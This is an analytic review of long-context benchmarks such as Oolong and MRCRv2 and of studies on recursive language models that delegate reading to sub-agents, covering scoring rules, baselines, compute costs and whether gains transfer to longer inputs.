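Bertsch and colleagues chose easy categories so that the difficulty would come from the length of the input. They also removed texts that two mid-range models both miscategorized. These made up less than 1% of each collection. Inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. An input of 131,000 tokens holds about 3,200 general-knowledge questions.

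Some questions about these inputs can be answered from a sample of the lines, and only an exact count requires reading all 3,200. For example, if 20% of the lines are about locations and 15% are about people, over 99% of random samples of 1,000 lines would correctly show that locations are more common.

Some published scores rest on a small part of *Oolong-synth*. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same 50 tasks as Zhang and colleagues, drawn from the general-knowledge collection at 131,000 tokens. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points. It may be wider because Bertsch and colleagues wrote 25 questions for each input, so one unusual input could affect half of the result.

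### Pairs of users

Zhang and colleagues made a quadratic version called *Oolong-Pairs*. It has 20 queries about the general-knowledge collection, and the answer to each is a list of all pairs of users who meet a given condition. In one query, both users must have at least one question about a number or a location. The F1 score falls for both missing and wrong pairs.

The number of possible pairs grows quadratically, but the amount of reading does not, because all 20 queries set conditions on each user separately and none requires comparing one text with another. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, Qwen3-Coder used sub-agents to categorise the 787 questions in an input, a task that grows linearly with the number of questions. Its code then found 131 users who met the condition and paired them in a simple loop, producing 131 × 130/2 = 8,515 pairs.

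Those pairs take up about 128,000 characters, while the whole input has 77,000. A model without code has to write out every pair itself, so GPT-5's score of 0.1% when working alone may reflect the length of the answer as much as the difficulty of the reasoning. Qwen3-Coder avoided this problem by building the list in code, but it still failed the task because it wrote out a wrong answer instead of returning that list.

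Pairing also magnifies mistakes. If the sub-agents identify only 90% of the qualifying users, the list will contain only about 81% of the correct pairs.

### Dice rolls and spells

The other part of the benchmark, *Oolong-real*, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, the live Dungeons & Dragons show in the spell-count example. They come from a dataset that Rameshkumar and Bailey described in *Storytelling with Dialogue* (2020). The answers come from CritRoleStats, a fan project whose volunteers recorded the rolls and spells in each episode by hand. An input contains one to 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens.

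One question is "Total number of rolls across all the episodes?" It is hard to answer because the players talk over each other, joke and correct themselves. In one passage, they call out more than a dozen numbers while settling who acts first, but make only seven rolls, one each. In another, a player adds up several dice aloud, saying "Ten, 16, 18", where only 18 is the total.

The questions also differ in how easily the results from separate episodes combine:

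- Totals can simply be added.
- For the percentage of rolls that were 20s, each sub-agent has to return two counts, because averaging the percentages would give too much weight to episodes with few rolls.
- For the most common spell, each sub-agent has to return a full tally. Suppose the characters cast Fireball five times and Shield four times in one episode, then Cure Wounds five times and Shield four times in the next. Shield is the most common spell overall, although it comes second in both episodes.
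- Some questions concern a single episode, such as which spell came second in it. Markers separate the episodes, so code can pick out the right one and ignore the rest.

Since the show is popular, a model might have memorised the fans' statistics. To check, Bertsch and colleagues gave three models 100 of the questions without the transcripts, and the best run got six right.

### A score that falls when accuracy doesn't

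If the correct number is *y* and the model answers *ŷ*, the score is

0.75<sup>|*y* − *ŷ*|</sup>.

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by five scores 0.24. The score depends only on the absolute error, so answering 505 when the correct answer is 500 scores the same as answering 10 when it is 5.

This rule penalises long inputs. A model that undercounts by one in every episode scores 0.75 on one episode but 0.42 on three, although its accuracy per episode is the same. If its errors are equally likely to be one too high or one too low, they partly cancel out and the score falls more slowly.

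| Episodes | Every count one too low | Every count off by one, in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 0.001 | 0.44 |

The gap between two systems can change with length too. If another system undercounts by two per episode, the first system leads by 0.19 on one episode, 0.24 on three and almost nothing on 24. A lead can therefore grow or shrink on longer transcripts even if neither system gets better or worse at reading them.

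An answer that is a name or a date gets credit only if it is exactly right. Lists in *Oolong-real* get partial credit for overlap with the correct list, so their scores needn't fall as the input gets longer. If a list has one spell per episode and the model gets each right 80% of the time, its score should stay near 80% for any number of episodes. Gandhi and colleagues also used these scoring rules to reward the root agent in training.

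### Losing track, not misreading

A model could fail at *Oolong-synth* by putting texts in the wrong categories or by losing track of them. To separate these causes, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category on every line and retested four models, which then only had to find the relevant lines and count them. The models' scores rose by just 0.8 to 10.9 points.

The gains were not consistently larger on longer inputs, though we would expect them to be if many small labelling errors had been adding up. They were also no larger for GPT-5-nano than for the much stronger GPT-5. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is identifying and aggregating the information, not labelling it.

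This is good evidence about models that read everything in a single pass, but it may not apply to a system that delegates. In a harness that runs code, the sub-agents supply the categories and a few lines of code can count them perfectly, so labelling errors may well become the main problem. Access to code could also explain part of such a system's lead over a model that can't run code.

In a similar experiment on *Oolong-real*, Bertsch and colleagues gave the models background knowledge about the game, such as the level of each spell. This raised GPT-5's score on single episodes by 3.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6. The experiment is less informative because the models still had to find the rolls and spells in the conversation, which is the hard part of reading these transcripts.

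### Reasoning until the tokens run out

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. On *Oolong-synth*, higher reasoning effort improved GPT-5-nano's scores only on shorter inputs. Past 64,000 tokens it made little difference, and at 256,000 it was slightly worse than low effort. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that high effort encourages the model to write down a category for every line, which works only while the categories fit in the context window.

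DeepSeek-R1 seems to label line by line even when there isn't enough room. If it uses 40 tokens on each of 3,200 lines, the labels alone take 128,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues had another model classify 2,400 of its reasoning traces, and 56.3% of them contained no answer. About three-quarters stopped mid-sentence, and about a quarter included reasoning about whether the task was feasible. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13% on *Oolong-synth*, which is worse than random guessing, but 32% on *Oolong-real*, where it can skip much of the text.

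Other models had the same problem. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored zero on *Oolong-synth* even with a limit of 256,000 output tokens, while the ordinary version averaged 41%. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit on 64% of the questions. However, the reasoning versions of the Olmo models did much better than the ordinary ones, so the effect depends on the model.

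GPT-5.2 often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, so GPT-5 gave about twice as many correct answers overall.

Many of these failures happen because models use a limited number of tokens poorly. Delegation can help because each sub-agent has its own token limit, but a single model might also improve by reasoning more briefly or attempting more questions. Some models already do well without sub-agents. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), for example, Kimi K2 did better on *Oolong* alone than with sub-agents.

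### What a loop can solve

Bertsch and colleagues concede that a simple loop could in theory solve *Oolong-synth* by calling a model on each line and adding up the labels with code. But they argue that a loop could solve many other benchmarks too, since a model could search a haystack one sentence at a time. They also argue that real users tend to hand over a whole document and ask their question without dividing up the work.

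This is a reasonable defence of *Oolong-synth* as a test of single-pass reading. In research on delegation, however, the loop is what the model has to learn. A good score shows that the model can write the loop, give its sub-agents clear instructions and combine their replies, but not that it can find a good place to split the input, because any line break works.

Bertsch and colleagues say that *Oolong-real* is much harder to split up, because understanding one remark can require a long stretch of earlier conversation. They gave GPT-5 a search tool and the ability to run code, with at most five steps per question. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the same one or two episodes directly. Simple search is evidently a poor substitute for reading, but this doesn't rule out delegation, because a sub-agent can read a continuous passage, whereas the search tool returned individual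 remarks.

Splitting is also harder within an episode than between episodes. The fans compiled their statistics one episode at a time, so for most questions an agent can safely cut at the episode markers. Gandhi and colleagues' instructions suggest much smaller pieces, about seven per episode, so their agents must handle cuts in the middle of a conversation. *Oolong-real* can therefore test whether a model has learned to handle such cuts and ask for replies that can be combined correctly.

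Longer transcripts mostly test whether a learned loop still works with more pieces. Even 24 episodes make only about 160 pieces of the suggested size, few enough for one layer of sub-agents, and Gandhi and colleagues consider a single layer the best approach to aggregation. Success on longer transcripts therefore can't show that a model has learned to recurse more deeply or to split an unfamiliar kind of problem.

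## Do the gains hold on documents longer than those in training?

Gandhi and colleagues tested transfer to longer documents on *Oolong-real*, the part of the Oolong benchmark about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show. They used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model with 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion for each token. They trained one version to delegate recursively and another to work alone. The delegating version scored higher at every length, including lengths about three times those in training, but both versions' scores fell steeply as the transcripts got longer.

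### From one episode to three

The training service limited this model's context window to 32,000 tokens. To speed up training, Gandhi and colleagues used only transcripts of up to 240,000 characters, or about 60,000 tokens. For the test they raised the window to 256,000 tokens and asked 650 questions about transcripts of up to 220,000 tokens. They divided the results by average length into three groups, which correspond to transcripts of one, two and three episodes.

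| Average score (0 to 1) | One episode (55K tokens) | Two episodes (118K) | Three episodes (175K) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive agent | 0.454 | 0.315 | 0.249 | 0.320 |
| Single agent | 0.351 | 0.183 | 0.129 | 0.203 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ratio | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The recursive agent's lead over the single agent stays roughly the same in absolute terms and grows in relative terms. At three episodes, the recursive agent keeps 55% of its one-episode score, while the single agent keeps 37%.

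If the groups are roughly equal in size, each has about 217 questions, and the margin of error on each lead is at most 0.07 to 0.09. The leads are therefore probably real, but the differences between them could be due to chance.

The longer transcripts contain several episodes, while almost all the training transcripts must have been single episodes, since an episode averages 55,000 tokens. A question about one episode might ask for the first spell cast, while a question about several might ask for the first spell in each, or for the total number of spells by the end of the second. The root agent then has to track which episode each piece belongs to, which didn't matter in training.

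The main agent also has more replies to combine, about 22 for three episodes instead of seven for one. The sub-agents' work changes much less. Nearly all the successful runs used a single level of sub-agents, so the execution tree gets wider rather than deeper.

The fall in score from one episode to two is hard to interpret because the questions also change. Transcripts of two and three episodes have the same types of question, so comparing them measures the effect of length more cleanly. From two episodes to three, the recursive agent keeps 79% of its score and the single agent keeps 70%.

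Gandhi and colleagues don't describe how they separated training episodes from test episodes, so some of the episodes in the longer transcripts may also have appeared in training. If so, the sub-agents had practised on some of the same text, and only combining episodes was new.

Gandhi and colleagues tested only the *Oolong-real* transcripts that fit into the 256,000-token test window, leaving out the longest ones. Their results therefore don't show how the recursive agent would do on a transcript too long for a single instance to hold.

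### How much of the fall comes from the scoring?

The small recursive networks that Yang and colleagues trained on arithmetic were still 96% accurate at nearly three times the training length. The recursive agent's score on transcripts fell by almost half over a similar range, although we might expect it to hold up because the pieces stay the same size.

Arithmetic answers are scored as right or wrong, but a count in *Oolong-real* loses a quarter of its remaining credit for each unit of error. This lowers scores on longer transcripts even if the agent reads every episode equally well.

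We can estimate the size of this effect by supposing that every question asks for a total and that accuracy per episode never changes. If the agent always makes the same error in the same direction, three episodes triple the error, which cubes the score. The recursive agent's 0.454 would fall to

0.454<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.09.

If the errors instead follow a bell curve centred on zero, they partly cancel out, and the score falls only to about 0.31.

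| Score | One episode | Two episodes | Three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive agent, actual | 0.454 | 0.315 | 0.249 |
| Recursive agent, if errors always go the same way | 0.454 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Recursive agent, if errors are random | 0.454 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Single agent, actual | 0.351 | 0.183 | 0.129 |
| Single agent, if errors always go the same way | 0.351 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Single agent, if errors are random | 0.351 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

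Both agents' actual scores lie between the two estimates, so the scoring rule could explain the whole drop, even if they read the longer transcripts as accurately as the shorter ones.

The rule also exaggerates the relative gap between the agents. If errors were always in the same direction, the recursive agent's score would grow from 1.3 to 2.2 times the single agent's as transcripts got longer, even if neither agent became worse at reading. If errors were random, the ratio would reach only 1.4. The actual ratio of 1.9 is therefore weak evidence that delegation becomes more valuable on longer transcripts.

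These estimates are rough because many questions don't ask for totals. Listing one spell per episode doesn't necessarily get harder as episodes are added, and finding the most common spell may get harder for reasons unrelated to the size of a counting error. The average error per episode for each type of question would show much more clearly whether the agents' reading got worse.

### A baseline that learned to search

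During training, the single agent had a 32,000-token context window, and the transcripts were usually much longer than that. Anything it printed stayed in its context, so it couldn't read a whole episode. Instead, it learned to search the transcript with Python by matching words and patterns.

The model's instructions were to print and read the text in most cases, and to rely on matching only if it was completely sure this would work. But printing a whole episode would have overflowed the context window, so reinforcement learning favoured searching instead.

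Searching works for some questions. Players often announce a "natural" roll, meaning the number on the die before bonuses. When one player says "I rolled a natural one", a search for that phrase finds a real roll. But in another passage that Bertsch and colleagues reproduce, a player encourages someone to roll again because "you might get natural 20". A search would count this as a roll of 20, while a model reading the conversation could recognize that the player was only hoping for one.

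At test time, the 256,000-token window could hold every transcript, but the single agent kept searching. On the three-episode questions where both agents got some credit, it processed only about 20,000 tokens across all its steps, so it can't have read the transcripts in full, which averaged 175,000 tokens.

The experiment therefore compares reading through sub-agents with searching, not with a single agent that has learned to read the whole transcript. In Bertsch and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it searched instead of reading. The recursive agent leads its baseline by 10 to 13 points. This suggests that the difference between reading and searching could explain the whole lead, although GPT-5 is a different model and used a different search tool.

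The ban on pattern matching also applied only to the recursive agent. A similar ban would have left the single agent with no good way to answer, so it would have been hard to use the same rules in both experiments.

Delegation is still useful in practice because it lets developers train a model on documents too long for their training system to handle at once. The recursive agent learned to process whole episodes with a window that could hold little more than half of one. But on questions where both agents got some credit, it took an average of 175 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the single agent.

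### When the recursive agent stopped splitting

During training, the recursive agent nearly lost its strategy of splitting the text and delegating the pieces. Between about 40 and 80 updates, the root agent began printing the entire transcript into its own context, which used up the window. It then went back to splitting and delegating.

Gandhi and colleagues describe this as a failure from which the agent quickly recovered. The failure also suggests that the small window helped keep the agent delegating. With a 256,000-token window in training, printing a whole episode would have worked, and the agent might have settled on that. It is an open question whether an agent trained that way would start delegating when a transcript became too long.

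At test time, the root agent had enough room to print every transcript, but nearly all its successful runs still used sub-agents. Both agents thus kept the strategies they had learned with the small context window, and the recursive agent's strategy was much better suited to longer transcripts.

This is evidence that the learned strategy carries over to longer inputs. It is weaker evidence that the agent learned when to delegate, since it kept delegating after the original reason for doing so no longer applied. Delegation may still have been the better choice, because models often read short pieces more accurately than long texts, but the experiment doesn't test this.

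### Models that read everything at once

Bertsch and colleagues tested models that received the whole transcript in a single pass. The table compares these models' scores with those of the two agents. All the models date from 2025, and current models probably do better at single-pass reading.

| | One episode | Two episodes | Three episodes | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.647 | 0.550 | 0.541 | 84% |
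| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.600 | 0.494 | 0.471 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.587 | 0.457 | 0.365 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.457 | 0.322 | 0.254 | 56% |
| **Recursive agent (Gandhi and colleagues)** | 0.454 | 0.315 | 0.249 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.506 | 0.330 | 0.267 | 53% |
| o3 | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.260 | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.499 | 0.299 | 0.239 | 48% |
| **Single agent (Gandhi and colleagues)** | 0.351 | 0.183 | 0.129 | 37% |
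| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.183 | 0.108 | 27% |

Gandhi and colleagues point out that their recursive agent approaches the overall scores of Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5-mini, which they describe as much larger models. They compare its average of 0.320 with published averages of 0.35 to 0.37, but the published averages weight each length equally. Calculated that way, the agent's average is 0.339, which is slightly closer to the larger models than Gandhi and colleagues suggest.

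That is impressive for a model of this size, but several other models retain as much of their score or more on longer transcripts. The recursive agent retains about the same share as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and its results at all three lengths are almost identical to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models retain a larger share. Gemini 3 Pro's score barely drops between two episodes and three, and Bertsch and colleagues found that the Gemini models still performed well on even longer transcripts.

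Gemini 3 Pro also did better on three episodes than the earlier calculation predicts. Starting from 0.647 and assuming random errors, the calculation gives about 0.50, but the model scored 0.541. Some of the questions don't get harder with length, which would help explain the difference. The result also shows that a model can do well on these transcripts without delegating.

The last row of the table is a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a small model with no training on this task, but it read the transcripts directly. On one episode it scored higher than the trained single agent, which confirms that an agent that searches is a weak baseline here. The recursive agent scored higher than Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 0.06 on one episode, 0.13 on two and 0.14 on three.

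This pattern favours delegation more than the comparison with the single agent does, because the delegating model's lead over a model that reads everything grows with length. But the two models differ in size and training, and Gandhi and colleagues used their own sample of questions. A stronger test would be to train the 30-billion-parameter model to read whole episodes in one pass, then test it on two and three episodes at a time.

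Training on short texts can help a model that reads the whole text in one pass handle longer ones. *LoongRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model, without sub-agents, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. It then tested the model on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts.

| Score on NarrativeQA | Up to 16K tokens | 16K–32K | 32K–64K |
|---|---|---|---|
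| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.7 | 35.2 | 42.4 |
| LoongRL-7B | 69.8 | 47.4 | 57.2 |
| Difference | 14.1 | 12.2 | 14.8 |

The improvement was as large on texts two to four times the training limit as on texts within it, so delegation is not the only method that can keep a roughly constant lead at greater lengths. However, many questions about a story depend on a few passages, so longer stories are an easier test of transfer than longer transcripts in which events must be counted throughout.

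### Two needles, then eight

Zhang and colleagues tested a much larger increase in length. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion weights, to work as the root agent of a Recursive Language Model with one level of sub-agents. The task was MRCRv2, which hides several similar passages, called needles, in a long synthetic conversation. For example, the model might have to reproduce the fifth of eight poems on the same topic.

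They trained the model with reinforcement learning for 150 updates on conversations of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two needles, then tested it on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight needles. The test conversations were about 16 times as long and had four times as many passages to tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues report that training on the shorter conversations also improved results on the longer ones. They tested the model in the same harness before training and after every 50 updates, so the harness alone can't explain an improvement that appeared only after training. The *Oolong-real* experiment lacks this comparison of the same system with and without training.

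What the model learned is less clear, because finding a few needles demands much less than aggregation. If the requests for the poems have a recognisable wording, a short program can find them all, pick out the fifth and copy the poem that follows:

```python
matches = find_all(context, request)
Final = matches[4]
```

Here `find_all` stands for whatever code collects the matching passages. The same two lines work for two needles or eight, and for 64,000 tokens or a million. A longer conversation takes slightly longer to search but gives the model no extra text to read. The code can also copy a long passage exactly, whereas a model writing it out might make mistakes.

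Training may therefore have taught the model to write a reliable search without making it better at delegating. That skill would still be useful and would transfer to longer inputs. But on *Oolong-real*, relying on search held the single agent back, because the text doesn't label each roll and spell in a form that code can recognise. One could test whether learning to delegate mattered by training the same model in the same harness without sub-agents and seeing whether it improved as much.

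### Longer inputs without any training in delegation

A harness can also help with long inputs when the model has not been specially trained to use it. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on inputs from about 8,000 tokens to about a million, by itself and as the root agent of a Recursive Language Model. The tasks were a needle-in-a-haystack test, questions from *Oolong-synth*, and the *Oolong-Pairs* questions about pairs of users.

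Above about 16,000 tokens, GPT-5 did better in the harness than alone. Its performance got worse in both settings as the inputs grew, but more slowly in the harness. The harness also let it handle inputs longer than its 272,000-token window, which it could not read alone. However, OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 on related skills.

A capable model can therefore write a loop that works on much longer inputs as soon as it has a suitable harness and instructions. Gandhi and colleagues give no scores for their 30-billion-weight model with sub-agents before training, so the *Oolong-real* result doesn't show whether training caused its strategy to transfer. If the model already lost little accuracy per episode on longer transcripts, training may have improved its reading and organising at every length without causing the transfer.

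## Do the gains come from delegation, from extra compute or from the harness?

On questions about transcripts, Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agent takes nearly nine times as many steps as the single agent. Its higher scores could come from this extra computation, which a single agent could also use, or from the harness, if an untrained model does just as well in it.

### Twenty-five attempts at each task

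To test the effect of extra computation, Gandhi and colleagues let the trained single agent attempt each task up to 25 times. They scored these attempts generously. A crafting task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, as though the agent could undo its crafting and start again. A transcript question gets the score of its best attempt, although in practice nobody would know which attempt was best.

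| | Single agent, one attempt | Single agent, best of 25 | Recursive agent, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, all tasks (%) | 73 | 87 | 96 |
| Crafting, hard tasks (%) | 20 | 48 | 88 |
| *Oolong-real* (0 to 1) | 0.187 | 0.291 | 0.320 |

In the crafting game, repeated attempts are a poor substitute for delegation. With 25 attempts at each hard task, the single agent solved only 48% of them. It would have solved 99.6% if it had a 20% chance on every attempt at every hard task, so it must have little or no chance on about half of them. Over all tasks, the success rate stopped rising after 15 attempts.

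On transcripts, the extra attempts close more than three-quarters of the gap. The recursive agent's remaining lead of 0.029 could be chance, although the agent is ahead at every length. But a realistic way of choosing among the attempts, such as taking the most common answer, would probably score lower than a perfect choice.

### Steps and tokens

Gandhi and colleagues measure computation in agent steps. 25 attempts at a transcript question take 3.3 times as many steps as one recursive run (197 against 60). But the recursive agent's steps are longer, so the ratio is different when measured in tokens.

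| Average per task | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Oolong-real*, all tokens | 15,100 | 324,800 |
| *Oolong-real*, output tokens | 900 | 67,500 |
| Hard crafting, all tokens | 8.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Hard crafting, output tokens | 26,000 | 72,000 |

On transcripts, 25 single attempts use about 378,000 tokens, 16% more than one recursive run. The 25 attempts write about 22,000 tokens in total, a third of the recursive agent's output. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens because the model produces them one at a time. So the recursive agent uses less computation than 25 attempts if we count steps, about the same if we count all tokens, and three times as much if we count only output.

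Caching would change these costs, but the published estimates of its effect are hard to use. For three-episode questions, they imply that the recursive agent processes only 19,000 new input tokens, although the transcripts average 175,000 tokens. The estimates seem to count text as cached as soon as an agent prints it.

On hard crafting tasks, the recursive agent uses a seventh as many tokens in total as the single agent but writes 2.8 times as many. These counts cover only tasks that both agents solved. The recursive agent averages 115 steps on those tasks but about 1,100 over all tasks, so it must average more than 3,000 on the tasks that the single agent failed. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how many tokens those runs used. Counting only tasks that both agents solved matters much less on transcripts, where the recursive agent averages about 60 steps either way.

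Extra computation can't explain every advantage of recursion. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the recursive model did far better on long calculations than the non-recursive one, although both wrote out the same steps, so the difference came from what each model read.

### A fixed chain of readers

Gandhi and colleagues also put their trained single-agent model into a harness called chain-of-agents, which divides a document in a fixed way. One model instance reads about the first 32,000 tokens and writes a summary of up to about 8,000 tokens. The next instance reads that summary and the following piece of the document, and so on, until a final instance answers the question.

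This system scored 0.203 on *Oolong-real*, below the recursive agent's 0.320. It took 5.5 steps per question, the fewest of any system in the comparison. But it has to read every transcript in full, which takes well over 100,000 tokens on average, at least seven times as many as a single attempt uses.

The result is evidence that reading the whole transcript isn't enough to explain the recursive agent's lead. Gandhi and colleagues take it as support for training models in the harness they will use. However, reinforcement learning had taught this model to search transcripts with Python, and the training didn't involve keeping a running summary. The original model might have done better in the chain, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test it there or with sub-agents of its own.

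### Taking the sub-agents out of the harness

Research on untrained models can separate the effects of a harness's parts. Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of sub-agents the root agent could launch from the Python session of a Recursive Language Model (RLM). They used 50 questions from *Oolong-synth*, with 131,000-token inputs, and the 20 queries of *Oolong-Pairs*, with 32,000-token inputs.

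| Score (%) | GPT-5, *Oolong-synth* | GPT-5, *Oolong-Pairs* | Qwen3-Coder, *Oolong-synth* | Qwen3-Coder, *Oolong-Pairs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Python session, no sub-agents | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of sub-agents | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On *Oolong-Pairs*, most of the improvement over the model alone comes from the Python session, which can build a long list of pairs in a loop. On *Oolong-synth*, the session by itself makes GPT-5 worse. Without sub-agents, the code has to approximate each line's category from keywords. Adding one level of sub-agents raises the score by 20 points.

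Higher spending doesn't explain that increase. The average cost of a GPT-5 run on *Oolong-synth* rose only from $0.37 to $0.43 when Zhang and colleagues added sub-agents, and on *Oolong-Pairs* it fell from $0.69 to $0.33. The sub-agents ran on the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so the runs may still have used more tokens.

Whether sub-agents help also depends on the harness. In another comparison, GPT-5 could run code and launch sub-agents, but the whole input was in its context window. It scored 40.0% on *Oolong-synth*, slightly worse than with no harness. With the text stored outside the context window, it scored 36.0% without sub-agents and 56.0% with them, so neither sub-agents nor external storage helped alone.

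More levels have opposite effects on the two models. GPT-5 gains another 18 points on *Oolong-Pairs* at almost the same cost, although the size of this gain is uncertain because there are only 20 queries. Its score on *Oolong-synth* barely changes, which makes sense because one level is enough to categorise a list of lines.

Adding a second level of delegation lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on *Oolong-synth* from 48% to 26%, which is worse than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's programming mistakes. With two levels, the sub-agents get their own Python sessions, so they can make the same syntax errors as the root agent and send failed results back to it. These errors don't always outweigh the benefits of a second level, which raised Qwen3-Coder's score from 45% to 68% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions about 1,000 documents.

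Better instructions can partly substitute for training. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. It scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM, but in mathematics the harness reduced its score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints about how to split the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. GPT-5.2 could evidently use a good split without any change to its weights, but it often didn't find one by itself.

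### The case that recursion matters little

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, by researchers at Apple, argues that recursion is not the main reason RLMs work. Its alternative, SRLM, runs the root agent eight times in parallel, keeps the runs that agree on the most common answer, and picks one based on the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Since these runs already share an answer, the last step should seldom change the result, and the method is close to a majority vote.

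With GPT-5, eight runs without any sub-agents beat a single RLM run with them on all three benchmarks:

- 74.1% against 59.5% on CodeQA, a set of questions about large collections of program files
- 94.6% against 86.0% on BrowseComp-Plus
- 60.7% against 53.0% on *Oolong-synth*

A single GPT-5 run did better without sub-agents on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. Qwen3-Coder scored 20.0% on CodeQA by itself, 53.8% with a Python session, and 59.8% with both the session and sub-agents, so the session accounts for 85% of the improvement.

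This is a strong case that sub-agents are unnecessary for many questions about long inputs. But comparing eight runs without sub-agents to one run with them changes both the number of runs and the use of sub-agents. The Apple researchers matched the systems on waiting time, which hardly increases when the runs are parallel, but eight runs take roughly eight times as much computation as one. It would be fairer to compare the systems using the same number of runs for each.

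| Change in score from adding sub-agents (points) | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | *Oolong-synth* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one run | −5.7 | −3.7 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5, eight runs | −5.2 | −2.2 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, one run | +6.0 | +0.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder, eight runs | +5.9 | +9.6 | +5.9 |

Sub-agents help Qwen3-Coder on every benchmark, and they help both models on *Oolong-synth*. Each model scores highest on *Oolong-synth* when it combines sub-agents with eight runs. GPT-5 does better without sub-agents only on the two benchmarks where the answer depends on a few files or documents, and code can often find those by searching. Aggregation tasks give sub-agents more to do because every line has to be read.

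The size of the benefit from sub-agents is very uncertain. GPT-5 with a Python session and no sub-agents scored 36.0% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 50.5% in Apple's, on what should be the same 50 questions. Adding sub-agents raised the score by 20 points in the first test and 2.5 in the second. Apple used GPT-5-mini to judge the answers, which may explain some of the difference between the tests, and with only 50 questions, much of it could also be due to chance.

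The two groups also disagree about shorter inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better as an RLM than alone on inputs above about 16,000 tokens, whereas the Apple researchers found that RLMs mostly did worse than the model alone on inputs below 131,000 tokens.

### A second level in a smaller test

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Daren Wang tested DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 with one and two levels of sub-agents. He used a needle-in-a-haystack task and *Oolong-synth*, whose inputs had at most about 65,000 tokens.

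| Score (%) | DeepSeek, *Oolong-synth* | Kimi, *Oolong-synth* | DeepSeek, needle | Kimi, needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 86.6 | 100 | 100 |
| One level of sub-agents | 42.1 | 60.0 | 85 | 90 |
| Two levels | 33.7 | 55.0 | 70 | 90 |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink". In the records of individual runs, DeepSeek with two levels of recursion was asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, but it ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Instead of the answer, Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python that would print it. Average time on the needle task rose from 3.6 seconds for DeepSeek alone to 344.5 seconds with two levels of recursion.

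The scores are weaker evidence than the examples. Each comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the drops from one level to two on *Oolong-synth* amount to one or two questions. DeepSeek's apparent gain from the first level is also misleading. Working alone, it found the answers but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. The harness may only have made it format more answers correctly.

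The results are consistent with the Apple finding that a capable model can lose accuracy in the harness when the input already fits easily in its context window. They also support Zhang and colleagues' explanation of Qwen3-Coder's decline, since many of the failures come from confusion about how to use the session. Training in the harness might prevent those mistakes, so deep recursion's failure in untrained models doesn't show that it would fail in trained ones. Gandhi and colleagues' trained agents used deep recursion successfully in the crafting game.

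### Giving every sub-agent a full set of tools

In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026), each sub-agent has the same tools as its parent, including files, search, code and the ability to launch further sub-agents, up to a default limit of three levels. The root agent writes a script that assigns one or more entries of a document to each sub-agent and runs the sub-agents in parallel.

They tested the system on 199 *Oolong-synth* questions with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Using GPT-5 throughout, it scored 81.4%. The best earlier score, 71.8%, came from a version of the Codex coding agent that also ran on GPT-5 and mostly classified entries by matching patterns. An RLM had scored 64.4%, and GPT-5 had scored 59.2% when reading the whole document.

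Lumer and colleagues attribute the 9.6-point improvement to the harness because the model stayed the same. But the two harnesses may have used very different amounts of computation, and Lumer and colleagues didn't count the tokens. One document in the test has 1,772 entries, and a system that launches even one sub-agent for every ten entries makes far more model calls than one that matches patterns in a loop. Lumer and colleagues also took the comparison scores from earlier work by Cao and colleagues instead of rerunning those systems. They didn't vary the number of recursion levels, so we can't tell whether recursion contributed anything beyond the first layer.

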